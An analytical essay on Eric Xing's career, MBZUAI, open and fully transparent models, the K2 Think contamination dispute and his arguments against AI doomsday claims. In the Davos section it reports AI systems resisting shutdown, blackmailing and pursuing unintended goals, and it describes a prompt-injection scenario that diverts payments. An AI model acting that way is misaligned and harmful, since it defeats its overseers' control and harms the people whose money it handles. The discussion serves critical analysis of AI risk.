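# Eric Xing on open AI models and AI risk

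## Eric Xing's career and the university he leads

Eric Xing (邢波) is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. He is president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He has publicly rejected the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The summary of his essay *The RenAIssance* on the World Economic Forum's *Eric Xing* page contrasts "dystopian portrayals" of AI with a coming "Age of Empowerment". He also wants developers to release their AI models for others to download, study and build on. "Open source applies pressure on closed systems," he told Goldman (2025) in *What Eric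 Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*.

### From biology to machine learning

Xing earned a physics degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then moved to Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he finished a doctorate in molecular biology in 1999. He wrote his dissertation on how two genes that normally restrain cell growth, Rb and p53, stop working in a cancer of the esophagus. He finished a second doctorate, in computer science, at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2004. For that thesis he used probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain quantities as a network showing which ones depend on which. He applied them to finding recurring patterns in DNA and to working out which genetic variants sit together on one chromosome.

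One of Xing's three advisers at Berkeley was Stuart Russell, who later became a leading voice on the risk that AI escapes human control. They also co-wrote a paper on a method for learning from examples of similar pairs how alike any two items are. Russell began his public warnings about a decade after Xing left, so in disagreeing with him, Xing is hardly rejecting what Russell taught him.

Jeannette Wing, now head of research at Columbia University, recruited Xing to his first faculty job, at Carnegie Mellon, according to *For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence* (Currin, 2025). He has written or contributed to more than 400 papers and reports. His official MBZUAI profile, *Professor Eric Xing*, highlights six. The closest to AI safety is a 2019 paper on the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its robustness (roughly, its resistance to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors).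 The others deal with statistical methods, images, text and genes.

Xing became a company founder through his research on running machine learning across many computers. Some jobs had become too large for one machine, and splitting them up took a lot of difficult programming. *Petuum* (2013) describes a framework that divides the work in two ways. In data parallelism, each machine processes its own share of the data and sends corrections to a shared model. In model parallelism, each machine updates a different part of the model. Some parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, settle early, so the software gives more computing time to those still changing.

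The later *Strategies and Principles of Distributed Machine Learning on Big Data* (2015) shows more clearly what the programmer gained. The programmer writes the few mathematical functions that define the learning method, and the framework manages the machines. One component, Poseidon, replaced the memory routines in Caffe, an established deep learning program for a single machine, so that Caffe could run on graphics processors across a cluster. People who already knew Caffe did not have to learn a new tool.

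Petuum Inc. launched as a Carnegie Mellon spinoff in July 2016, with Xing as chief executive. By January 2017 it had raised $15 million in venture capital (Spice, 2017, *Spinoff's Platform Helps Tackle Large Machine Learning Problems*). That October it closed a $93 million round led by a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, bringing the total to $108 million (Spice, 2017, *CMU Spinoff Petuum Receives $93M in New Round of Funding*).

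### A state university and its owners

The UAE announced MBZUAI in October 2019 and billed it as the world's first graduate university for AI. Its interim president was Michael Brady, an emeritus professor at Oxford, according to Times Higher Education's *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university* (2019). Xing took over in January 2021. The university is named after Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and now president of the UAE. From the start it offered every student a full scholarship, a stipend, health insurance and housing, according to The National's *World's first artificial intelligence university to open in Abu Dhabi*.

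The university has grown quickly. In February 2025 it had nearly 400 students and 80 faculty members, according to Sifted's *How the ‘Stanford of the Middle East’ is attracting top European researchers* (2025). By August 2026 MBZUAI (2026) reported more than 900 students and 140 faculty. The state pays for nearly all of this. Xing told Sifted that salaries compete with those in industry, and professors get research money up to a cap without applying for grants. He described the university to Goldman as "Bell Labs plus a university", referring to the AT&T laboratory behind much of modern computing and communications.

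Accounts differ on who owns intellectual property that comes out of the campus. The government keeps all of it, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi AI university draws US students* (2025). A few months earlier, Xing had said that the university has an interest in such property but does not "insist" on keeping it when researchers start companies, and that it considers each case separately. Both statements may be true if the state owns everything by default and gives some of it up.

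The president has limited independence. According to MBZUAI's *Leading with purpose*, the chairman of the Executive Council appoints him on the nomination of the board of trustees, and he works under the board's direction and supervision. In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of its council on AI, reconstituted the board. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) lists Xing among the members, along with Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD.

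Several of the other trustees have ties to G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI conglomerate. Peng Xiao is its chief executive and Martin Edelman is its general counsel. The board's chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs the sovereign investment company Mubadala, and the Milken Institute's 2023 biography, *Khaldoon Al Mubarak*, also lists him as a G42 board member. Four of the five directors of MGX, a state investment fund for AI, received seats on the university's board, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*.

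The university also builds foundation models with G42, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. These are large, general-purpose models that other people adapt to particular uses. One of them is Jais, an Arabic-English model. EnterpriseAM's summary of a Bloomberg feature listed research support for G42 and for Edge, a state-linked defense group, among the university's functions, aimed at making the UAE less dependent on foreign AI companies. The same feature reported that 70% of graduates stay in the country. In November 2026 the first students of a new applied AI program included staff of the national oil company Adnoc and the satellite company Space42, according to The National's *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology* (2026).

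The Institute of Foundation Models now does most of the university's large-model work. MBZUAI launched the institute in May 2025 with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Sunnyvale, California (MBZUAI, 2025). It develops Jais, the K2 language models and PAN, a "world model" that simulates how an environment changes in response to actions. The institute says it wants to produce "the world's leading models", a goal it shares with the companies at the front of the field, and to publish them openly.

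In 2024 Xing also co-founded GenBio AI, an American startup, and he is its chief scientist. His co-founders include David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year for designing proteins. The company wants to build an "AI-driven digital organism", or AIDO, a set of models that would let researchers simulate the effects of medical treatments. MBZUAI, where Xing is president, also counts AIDO among its own research projects, according to Zawya's *MBZUAI opens applications for first masters and PhD cohorts in computational biology*.

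### What Xing stands to gain

These roles give Xing a stake in both of his main positions. He runs an institute that trains large models, and its trustees include people who invest in AI on behalf of Abu Dhabi. If governments restricted the development of advanced AI because they believed it endangers humanity, the restrictions would apply to his institute. GenBio AI gives him a more specific interest. A common fear is that AI will help people make biological weapons, and rules to prevent that could easily apply to a company that models living organisms.

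Xing is fairly frank about how openness benefits his employer. He told Goldman that open source was a strategic choice that gives researchers outside the United States and China access to advanced tools and builds the UAE's standing in AI. A university that cannot match the sales of OpenAI or Google has good reason to compete by giving models away. Doing so still means giving up something of value, since according to Semafor the models would belong to the state that paid for them.

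Because of these interests, Xing's word alone should not count for much on whether AI is safe, and his arguments need checking against evidence from people who do not work for him. He may still be right, and the heads of closed AI companies have interests too.

### Closed, open-weight and fully transparent models

"Open source" covers very different practices in AI. The models described this way are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text to predict the next piece of text, which can then answer questions and write. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights, and developers differ in how much they release besides the weights.

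OpenAI's GPT-4 is a closed model. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in questions and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, though the data and training code may stay private. Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot that Xing helped advise, is an open-weight model. Its makers published the weights and the code but not the conversations they trained it on.

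A fully transparent model comes with its weights, training data, code, logs and training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. K2-65B, from the LLM360 project that MBZUAI supports, is an example. Researchers who have only the weights can test what a model does and change it, but with the data and checkpoints they can also study how it came to behave that way and check whether test questions were in its training data. Whether developers release everything or only the weights, they give up control of the model, because nobody can recall weights that other people have copied.

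### Vicuna and Chatbot Arena

Vicuna came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, when academic researchers had few good chatbots whose inner workings they could examine. The team started from LLaMA, a Meta model trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. They collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, removed low-quality samples and split long conversations into pieces short enough for the model to process. They fine-tuned LLaMA on this data, which means they continued its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They adjusted the weights based only on how well the model predicted the chatbot's side of each conversation. The run took one day on eight graphics processors and cost about $300, according to LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023). That figure excludes the far larger amount Meta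 spent training LLaMA, which took 135,000 processor-hours.

The announcement became known for the claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team got that number by having GPT-4 grade the two models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and a follow-up paper examined how far such grading can be trusted.

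Xing had a modest part in the project. The announcement lists nine students as the team and Xing as one of three advisers. He is the tenth of 13 authors on the follow-up paper, which gives his affiliations as Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI. Two of its three joint first authors were at Berkeley and the third was at Stanford. MBZUAI and ten companies gave money to the project.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented two ways to compare chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a public website. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. One can then rank the models by average win rate, the mean of a model's win rates against each of the others. MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, each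 with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding.

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people. They showed it a question with two answers and asked it to pick a winner or declare a tie. Then they swapped the order of the answers and asked again, counting a win only if the same answer won both times. On MT-bench, they compared its verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. "Agreement" here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

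| First answers on MT-bench | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The famous result in the top row needs careful reading. It excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order, which together make up about a third of the comparisons, presumably the closest ones. The table also doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people do. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individual people with the majority vote and got 90% agreement with ties left out, which is the ceiling for any judge by this measure. GPT-4 came close to it.

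They also found weaknesses. When two answers were very similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time after their order was swapped. On math questions, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when the researchers first had it solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution. Fine-tuning a small LLaMA model on 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Much of Vicuna's apparent closeness to ChatGPT was therefore probably a similarity in style. The researchers also acknowledged that their paper "largely neglects safety", so a high score on either benchmark is no evidence that a model is safe to release.

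The approach caught on anyway. *FairJudge* (2026) still cites MT-bench and Chatbot Arena as the frameworks that established this kind of evaluation at scale. The judges did worse on later tests. In *JudgeBench* (2024), where only one answer in each pair is correct, GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, picked the correct one about 57% of the time, even when prompted to work out its own answer first.

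## Why Xing rejects AI doomsday claims

Xing does think AI can be dangerous. In July 2021, half a year into his presidency, he told Wired Middle East that researchers were building "monster models" faster than they could understand them (*The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university wants to defuse a tech ‘atomic bomb’*, 2021). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Google had just announced a model with 1.6 trillion. Physicists know roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, he said, but nobody can predict what a model that size will learn. He also doubted that the size was necessary, since a model 1% as large might do the same job.

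Xing also complained about debugging. Engineers can usually find the part that failed after a plane crash, he said, but AI researchers rarely trace errors that way because the work is tedious and earns them little. He imagined a power plant where an AI system gives absurd recommendations, the staff don't notice, and an industrial accident follows. He would also call it an accident if a self-driving car hit someone, because the cause would be a bug and the car would have no intention of killing. He thought a *Terminator*-style machine revolt was technically impossible for at least the next few hundred years.

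Xing's early warnings are consistent with his later attacks on "doomers", because he worries that machines will fail and doesn't believe they will rebel. However, the two risks are harder to separate than he suggests. If nobody can tell what a large model has learned, nobody can rule out that it has learned to pursue a goal its makers never intended. That would also be a bug, and the damage could be severe even if it were accidental.

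In March 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on developing advanced AI. Although Xing criticises monster models, he said that "anxiety and fear" had driven the letter, not "factual risk", according to The Buzz Business' *AI for a greener tomorrow* (2023), a promotional feature about his university. He argued against AI doomsday claims in The National that November, in *Ignore the doomerists* (2023), and at length in an essay for the World Economic Forum, *The RenAIssance* (2023). In January 2026 he defended much of his argument on a panel at Davos with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a nonprofit for safer AI, the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) has the transcript.

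### Growth curves and the bicycle

Xing argues in the essay that people who predict superintelligence are extrapolating from a few years of fast improvement. He says every technological growth curve eventually flattens because of physics, energy or the limits of the underlying approach, and gives the density of transistors on computer chips as an example. He compares the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to a bicycle. A better-trained rider, an electric motor and lighter materials all make a bicycle faster, but nobody concludes that it will one day fly. He saw no evidence that the transformer would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, without some major change of approach.

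Curves do flatten, but that doesn't tell us where they will. Transistor density doubled about every two years for roughly half a century before it slowed. The bicycle example isn't very reassuring either. The modern chain-driven bicycle appeared in the 1880s, and in 1903 the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, flew. They needed wings and an engine, so Xing is right that the design had to change, but the change didn't take very long.

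Some of Xing's estimates are out of date. In 2021 he didn't believe machines could beat an average 12th-grader at basic physics problems. At Davos less than five years later, he didn't object when Choi called models "amazing" at difficult math Olympiad problems, though she wouldn't trust one with her tax return.

### Four levels of intelligence

At Davos, Xing was more specific about what AI lacks. He said current language models have a textual or visual intelligence that amounts to "book knowledge". He had just been hiking in the Austrian Alps with travel guides, a map and chatbots to consult, and none of them helped much when the snow was too deep and he couldn't see the path. Handling those conditions takes physical intelligence, the ability to understand one's surroundings, plan a series of actions and adapt when conditions change. MBZUAI's *Beyond language* (2026) describes an interview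 in which he said that nobody learns to swim from a book. In a 2025 lecture reported by Currin, he said that a cat is probably smarter than a language model because the cat has some grasp of space and time.

Social intelligence comes next. It would let a model recognize its own limits and those of others, and split a job into two parts or a hundred. Xing said that no two language models had yet collaborated in this way, so nobody could ask one to help run a company or a country. The highest level is what he calls, for want of a better name, philosophical intelligence. A model at this level would be curious, and would look for data and explain things without being asked. He would expect to see "identity and agency" here, and he guessed that this was what worried Bengio, but he said, "We are very far from there."

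Harari called the news that AIs can't cooperate "wonderful" and hoped it was true and would stay true. Researchers at Xing's university, MBZUAI, are already working on a simpler kind of cooperation. In July 2026 the university announced, in *How AI collaboration during training can improve reasoning*, that models trained collaboratively had developed stronger and more diverse reasoning abilities.

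Xing could answer that training together is still not social intelligence, which would require models to know their own limits and divide up a job. Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) try to separate automation from real agency in *Critique of Agent Model*. According to the abstract, a true agent has its own internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. But Harari said at Davos that changing the world takes relatively little intelligence. If he is right, a system could lack all five structures and still do great harm, so its distance from Xing's upper levels isn't very reassuring.

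### World models and PAN

Physical intelligence is the level Xing is trying to build himself, using world models. Such a model learns the probability distribution of an environment's next state s′ given the current state s and the action a, written s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a). An agent with such a model can simulate several plans and compare the results before acting.

Xing says video generators such as OpenAI's Sora don't do this, although they appear to. They turn a fixed prompt into a finished clip. They keep no lasting record of the scene, and an agent can't step in halfway to try a different action. At Davos he proposed testing a generator by asking it to turn the view through a full circle and checking whether it comes back to the same scene, which isn't guaranteed. *Business World Model* (2026), a paper from outside his group, also says these generators are not strictly world models, because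 they don't explicitly support reasoning and planning.

Xing also disagrees with Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, about how to train a world model. In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder h condenses each observation o into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor f then estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action a. Training reduces the gap between the estimate, f(h(oₜ), aₜ), and the embedding of the actual next observation, h(oₜ₊₁). LeCun predicts embeddings rather than what a camera will see because he considers predicting every visual detail wasteful and intractable.

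Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, prefer what they call a generative approach. They worry that JEPA can minimize its training error without learning anything, because the predictor is always right if the encoder gives every observation the same embedding. JEPA's developers add terms to the training objective to prevent this collapse, but Xing's group considers these awkward to tune and thinks the encoder may still discard details that matter. Their own design adds a decoder g, which turns the predicted embedding back into video. Training then compares g(f(h(oₜ), aₜ)) with the real next observation, oₜ₊₁, so a useless embedding produces a visibly wrong picture. At Davos, Xing presented this as a safety advantage too, saying that a system that learns only in internal representations gives people too few chances to see what is going wrong and steer it.

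*PAN* (2025) describes a working version. The user supplies a starting image and a plain-language instruction, such as "open the oven." An encoder and a language model, both taken from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, produce a compact description of the next state. A diffusion decoder then turns that description into a short video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. That video becomes the starting point for the next instruction. The language model contributes general knowledge about cause and effect, and the decoder adds the visual detail.

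The team tested whether this helps an agent plan. A separate AI model proposed several actions, PAN simulated each one, and the model chose the action whose result came closest to the goal. Compared with the same model working alone, success rose by 26.7 percentage points on household robot tasks and 23.4 points on tabletop tasks. The tests were small. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), the same team's paper on the benchmark, reports 15 household scenarios and 47 tabletop cases, so the gains correspond to four more household successes and 11 more tabletop successes.

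The results also don't settle the argument with LeCun, because the team kept PAN's encoder frozen throughout training. A frozen encoder can't collapse, whatever the training objective.

*World Reasoning Arena* also reports that current world models fall well short of humans at reasoning about hypothetical situations, which supports Xing's view that the field is at an early stage. But *Critiques of World Models* presents PAN as the basis for a future AGI system. Xing can hardly treat the missing capabilities as a lasting reason for calm while his institute works to supply them.

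### From clever machine to hostile machine

Xing thinks the doomsday story would fail even if AI became much more capable. In the essay he describes the story as a series of jumps in which ChatGPT becomes encyclopedic, then turns into AGI, then into a superintelligence with emotions, consciousness and the power to reproduce, and finally turns on humanity, with nothing able to stop it. Each jump would need scientific breakthroughs that he considers probably impossible, and he says "doomers" ignore their obligation to prove any of it. Some of the scenarios he criticizes are easy to dismiss, such as AI making plants give off poison gas or draining the sun of energy, both from an Oxford Union debate.

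Asking for evidence at each step is fair, since a chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them. But the stronger arguments for AI risk don't include consciousness or hatred among the steps. At Davos, Choi gave the standard example of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and kills everyone to make one more. Such an AI has to be very capable and have the wrong goal, but it doesn't need to feel anything.

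Bengio said that in a number of experiments, AI systems had already pursued goals nobody chose for them, resisted shutdown and even resorted to blackmail. Xing didn't dispute this. He replied later in the discussion that today's systems don't even learn from their own conversations, and that he couldn't imagine something of such "dumbness" becoming superintelligent and coming after us. His reply concerns how capable AI is now and doesn't rebut Bengio's point about goals. Xing's own research program has a mild form of the same problem. He and his colleagues propose training agents inside simulated worlds, and the newsletter Turing Post points out that such agents may learn to exploit flaws in the simulation.

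The essay also dismisses the idea of AI "transcending" human intelligence, on the grounds that nobody has a clear measure of intelligence and that microscopes and calculators already outdo people. But a microscope doesn't choose what to do next, as an AI system can. In his 2025 lecture, Xing more usefully suggested that people stop arguing about intelligence and look at what a system can do, an approach that those who worry about AI risk could also accept.

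Xing's position leaves open who bears the burden of proof. The panel's moderator, Nicholas Thompson, said people will accept perhaps a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear plant exploding, while some predictions put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 10%. Even someone who thinks 10% is far too high can want more reassurance than the fact that nobody has proved the danger. Xing wanted more reassurance in 2021, when he compared AI unfavorably with aircraft engineering. At Davos he said he didn't know exactly how to measure the risk and asked Bengio, who answered that developers should measure it continuously because a single evaluation is not enough.

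### Control points

Xing's most practical argument is that a harmful idea has to pass several barriers before it becomes a harmful act. At Davos, he said that anyone can look up the basic design of a nuclear bomb but hardly anyone can build one, because that takes materials and laboratories that governments control. He calls such barriers "checkpoints", but "control points" avoids confusion with training checkpoints. He argued that AI faces one more control point than a human bomb-maker does, because it is software and has to get out of the computer before it can do physical harm.

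Bengio objected that people can act on an AI's behalf, and that eventually robots will too. Xing replied that those people also face control points. This is a good answer for bombs, since an AI's human helper has no easier access to enriched uranium than anyone else. It is weaker for biology, where Bengio's own example was an AI that could design a virus capable of killing half the population. Making the virus would require a laboratory but no uranium, and Xing acknowledged that a virus, unlike a person, isn't subject to control points.

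Harari's objection was more basic, because much of the harm he had in mind can be done entirely within computers. He said that an AI dropped in the African savanna and told to take over the world can do nothing, but that the job is far easier in the financial system, which consists entirely of information, because humans have already built the machinery. He added that social media algorithms had helped to wreck public life in about ten years. He called these algorithms "extremely primitive", and they would hardly qualify for book knowledge on Xing's scale.

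The barriers inside the computer are unreliable too. Bengio said that ordinary software keeps a program's instructions separate from the files it reads, but today's AI models don't, so someone can hide instructions in the data and the model may follow them. He said this is why jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, are so easy, and that the monitors and guardrails companies add still don't work well enough. Suppose a model with access to a company's payments reads text containing hidden instructions and sends the money to a thief. Xing could fairly call that a bug, much like the ones he worried about in 2021, but his extra control point wouldn't stop it, because nothing has to leave the computer.

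The essay cites Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion as disasters caused by human management rather than technology. They are odd examples for someone who relies on human control points, because in both cases people were in charge of the safeguards that failed.

Xing does accept that some will fail. He compared AI to a virus that a population learns to live with. There are "some casualties", he said, but society comes out stronger. This is a reasonable account of how people have adapted to many technologies, but it assumes that most people survive long enough to adapt. At Davos, Harari mainly asked how humanity could ensure a second chance if it gets AI wrong the first time. He pointed out that learning to run an industrial society took 200 years and terrible wars. Xing responded by turning to control points, which may prevent some errors but don't provide a way to recover from the largest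 ones.

### Who gains from regulation

Xing wrote the essay just after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In it, he accused "doomers" of panicking governments, whether they meant to or not. He wrote that the resulting regulation would benefit large technology companies and hurt startups and open-source developers, and that it was designed to do so.

The essay names no law, clause or lobbyist in support. Xing could have cited as evidence that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. Licensing tends to favor companies that can afford lawyers, since fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers.

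But the main American measure of the time, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, doesn't fit the theory well. It required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used. The requirement therefore applied to the richest companies and to almost no open-source developers. A plan to protect Big Tech's profits also doesn't explain the views of Bengio, a university professor who told the Davos panel that he was as worried as anyone about the concentration of power.

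Xing supports some regulation. He told The Buzz Business that AI needs a framework that treats academic research differently from real-world deployment. The distinction is sensible for most technologies, and it would also benefit Xing, who is president of a research university that trains large models. It works less well for AI if a model can do damage while researchers are still testing it.

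## Fully transparent models and the claim that openness makes AI safer

In 2021 Xing complained that AI researchers rarely trace a failure back to its cause. Outsiders can hardly do this if the developer keeps the training records private. LLM360, a project that researchers at MBZUAI, Petuum and several American universities launched in December 2023, publishes those records. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) compared 14 earlier open models in *LLM360* and found that the more recent of them tended to disclose less. Meta released Llama 2 with its training settings but without its data or training code, and the French company Mistral released little beyond the weights of its first model.

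LLM360 wasn't the first project of its kind. Pythia, a family of models released earlier in 2023, came with its data, code and 154 checkpoints for each size. But its developers trained it on only 0.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while newer models were trained on a trillion or more.

### What outsiders can do with Amber

An outsider can check the training data for test questions and for slanted or missing material, and can avoid repeating the same text when training the model further. Someone with enough computers can use the code and settings to repeat the whole training run. Checkpoints let others start partway through. A hospital's engineers, for example, could take a half-trained model and continue training it on medical text. To resume properly, they would also need the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each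 weight. Outsiders can also use the logs to see when training went wrong.

Amber, LLM360's first model, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.26 trillion tokens. The team shuffled the data, split it into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint for each chunk. Anyone can therefore look up which data Amber had been trained on at each checkpoint.

Suppose a researcher wants to know when Amber memorized a certain passage. The researcher gives a checkpoint the first 32 tokens, has it write the next 32, and counts how many match the original. For a prompt of k tokens and a continuation of l tokens, the memorization score is

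score(k, l) = (1/l) · Σᵢ₌₁ˡ 1[Sₖ₊ᵢ = Gₖ₊ᵢ]

where S is the real text, G is the model's version, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 24 of the 32 tokens match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model recited the passage exactly.

The researcher then repeats the test on other checkpoints. If the passage is in chunk 200 and the score jumps from 0.2 to 1 when Amber trains on that chunk, Amber almost certainly memorized it there. If the score was already 1, the passage may be boilerplate that is easy to predict, or an earlier chunk may contain a copy, which the researcher can search for. With only the final weights, the researcher could find that the model recites the passage but would have to guess when it learned to, and perhaps whether the passage was in the training data.

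Liu and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 passages from each chunk. Amber reproduced more than 1% of them exactly. Each checkpoint had memorized the newest text much better than older text. A chunk's score dipped a little after training moved on, then rose again.

Finding where a bias came from is harder. A researcher can run the same bias test on every checkpoint and see when the result changes. But because the team shuffled the data, every chunk contains roughly the same mixture, so the timing is little help in identifying the source. The researcher would have to go back to a checkpoint, remove the suspect material and train again. The search is easier with CrystalCoder, LLM360's second model, because its 143 checkpoints cover three stages of training, first on general text, then on a mixture with a lot of code, and then on mostly Python and web code. If a change begins at a boundary between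 stages, the researcher has a good idea of where to look.

The team disclosed its mistakes. It stored Amber's early checkpoints at lower precision than intended. It also failed to save the optimizer states, so the optimizer lost its running averages whenever training resumed. The paper's comparison table still marks Amber's optimizer states as released, an error readers can catch only because the team reported that it hadn't saved them.

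### Building a larger model

Amber was a weak model even in 2023, averaging 45.2 on four standard tests against 49.7 for LLaMA-7B, whose design it copied. The next question was whether a fully transparent model could perform as well as the models people used.

K2-65B, which has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, came much closer. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that it matched Llama 2 70B on standard tests and did better in math, coding and medicine, with about 35% less computation. That saving matches an estimate of roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations for K2-65B and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens. But by the time the report came out, Meta had released the stronger Llama 3.

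The team also published a record of two loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. It restarted training from earlier checkpoints, but let the failed runs continue for a few steps and released checkpoints from them so that others could study the problem. Because each checkpoint took up more than 100 gigabytes, the team uploaded only 120 of the 360 it had saved from the main stage of training, plus 20 from a second stage.

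| Model | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | December 2023 | 6.7 billion | Trained from scratch |
| K2-65B | January 2025 (report) | 65 billion | Trained from scratch |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Trained from scratch |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | MBZUAI's own models |

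### The dispute over K2 Think's scores

MBZUAI built K2 Think on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, instead of training its own base model, the general model produced by the first large training run. It did only the post-training, the later training that shapes a model for particular tasks. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could verify. Cheng, Fan and Hao (2025), in *K2-Think*, reported that the result matched or surpassed much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek v3.1. Its average across four sets of math problems was 67.99, according to a summary of *K2-Think*.

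Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days in a critique called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They came from the group behind MathArena, a benchmark that uses new math competitions so that models can't have seen the problems. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had warned in *MathArena* that many popular math tests are freely available online, which makes it hard to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it.

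The critique's most serious charge was data contamination, meaning that test questions had been in the training data. At least 87 of the 173 problems in the math test Omni-MATH-HARD were in K2 Think's training set, as were about 22% of the problems in a coding test. Omni-MATH-HARD also made up about two-thirds of the headline math score of 67.99, because the average gave every problem equal weight and the other three math sets have only 30 problems each.

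The ETH researchers also said that the comparison with other models was unfair. K2 Think worked from another model's plan, wrote three answers to each question and submitted the best one, while its rivals got a single attempt without help. Three tries would raise a 60% score to about 94% (1 − 0.4³) if the tries were independent and the model always recognized a correct answer. Real gains are smaller, because models tend to repeat their mistakes and can't always tell which answer is right. K2 Think's developers called it a "reasoning system" rather than just a model, so they were entitled to include these aids, but the rivals should have had them too. The researchers added that the developers had run some rivals below their best settings. In ETH's own tests, K2 Think fell well short of GPT-OSS 120B.

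For the next version, MBZUAI instead trained a new base model, K2-V2, on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as many as K2-65B. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and approaches the much larger Qwen3-235B. K2 Think V2 is a post-trained version of K2-V2. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the team checked the post-training data and removed questions that overlapped with its main benchmarks. It also had Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, test the model. The European Open Source AI Index lists public locations for the model's data, weights and code.

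In a March 2026 interview on the DataFramed podcast, Xing argued that an in-house base model with published data settles doubts of this kind. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues studied why some kinds of reinforcement learning seemed to improve Qwen2.5's math even when the feedback was of little use. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* reports that the progress on one popular test was mainly due to contamination, and that the same methods failed on newly written problems. Researchers who build on such a model can easily mistake memorized answers for gains from their own training method.

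But the overlap that ETH found was in K2 Think's post-training data, which its developers had chosen themselves. A new base model wouldn't have removed the overlapping questions. The developers had to remove them, and could have done so while still using Qwen2.5. Publishing data also doesn't make it fair to give one model three tries and another only one. Xing's answer therefore addresses a real weakness of the first K2 Think, but not ETH's main complaints.

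Published data do settle some questions about the base model. K2-V2's web text comes from TxT360, a public collection whose latest web snapshot dates from July 2024, so it can't contain the problems from AIME 2025, a math competition held the following February and one of the tests on which MBZUAI reports progress. Nobody outside Alibaba can check Qwen2.5's training data in the same way. Testing a model for contamination from the outside is no substitute, because Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that developers of reasoning models can easily evade the detection methods.

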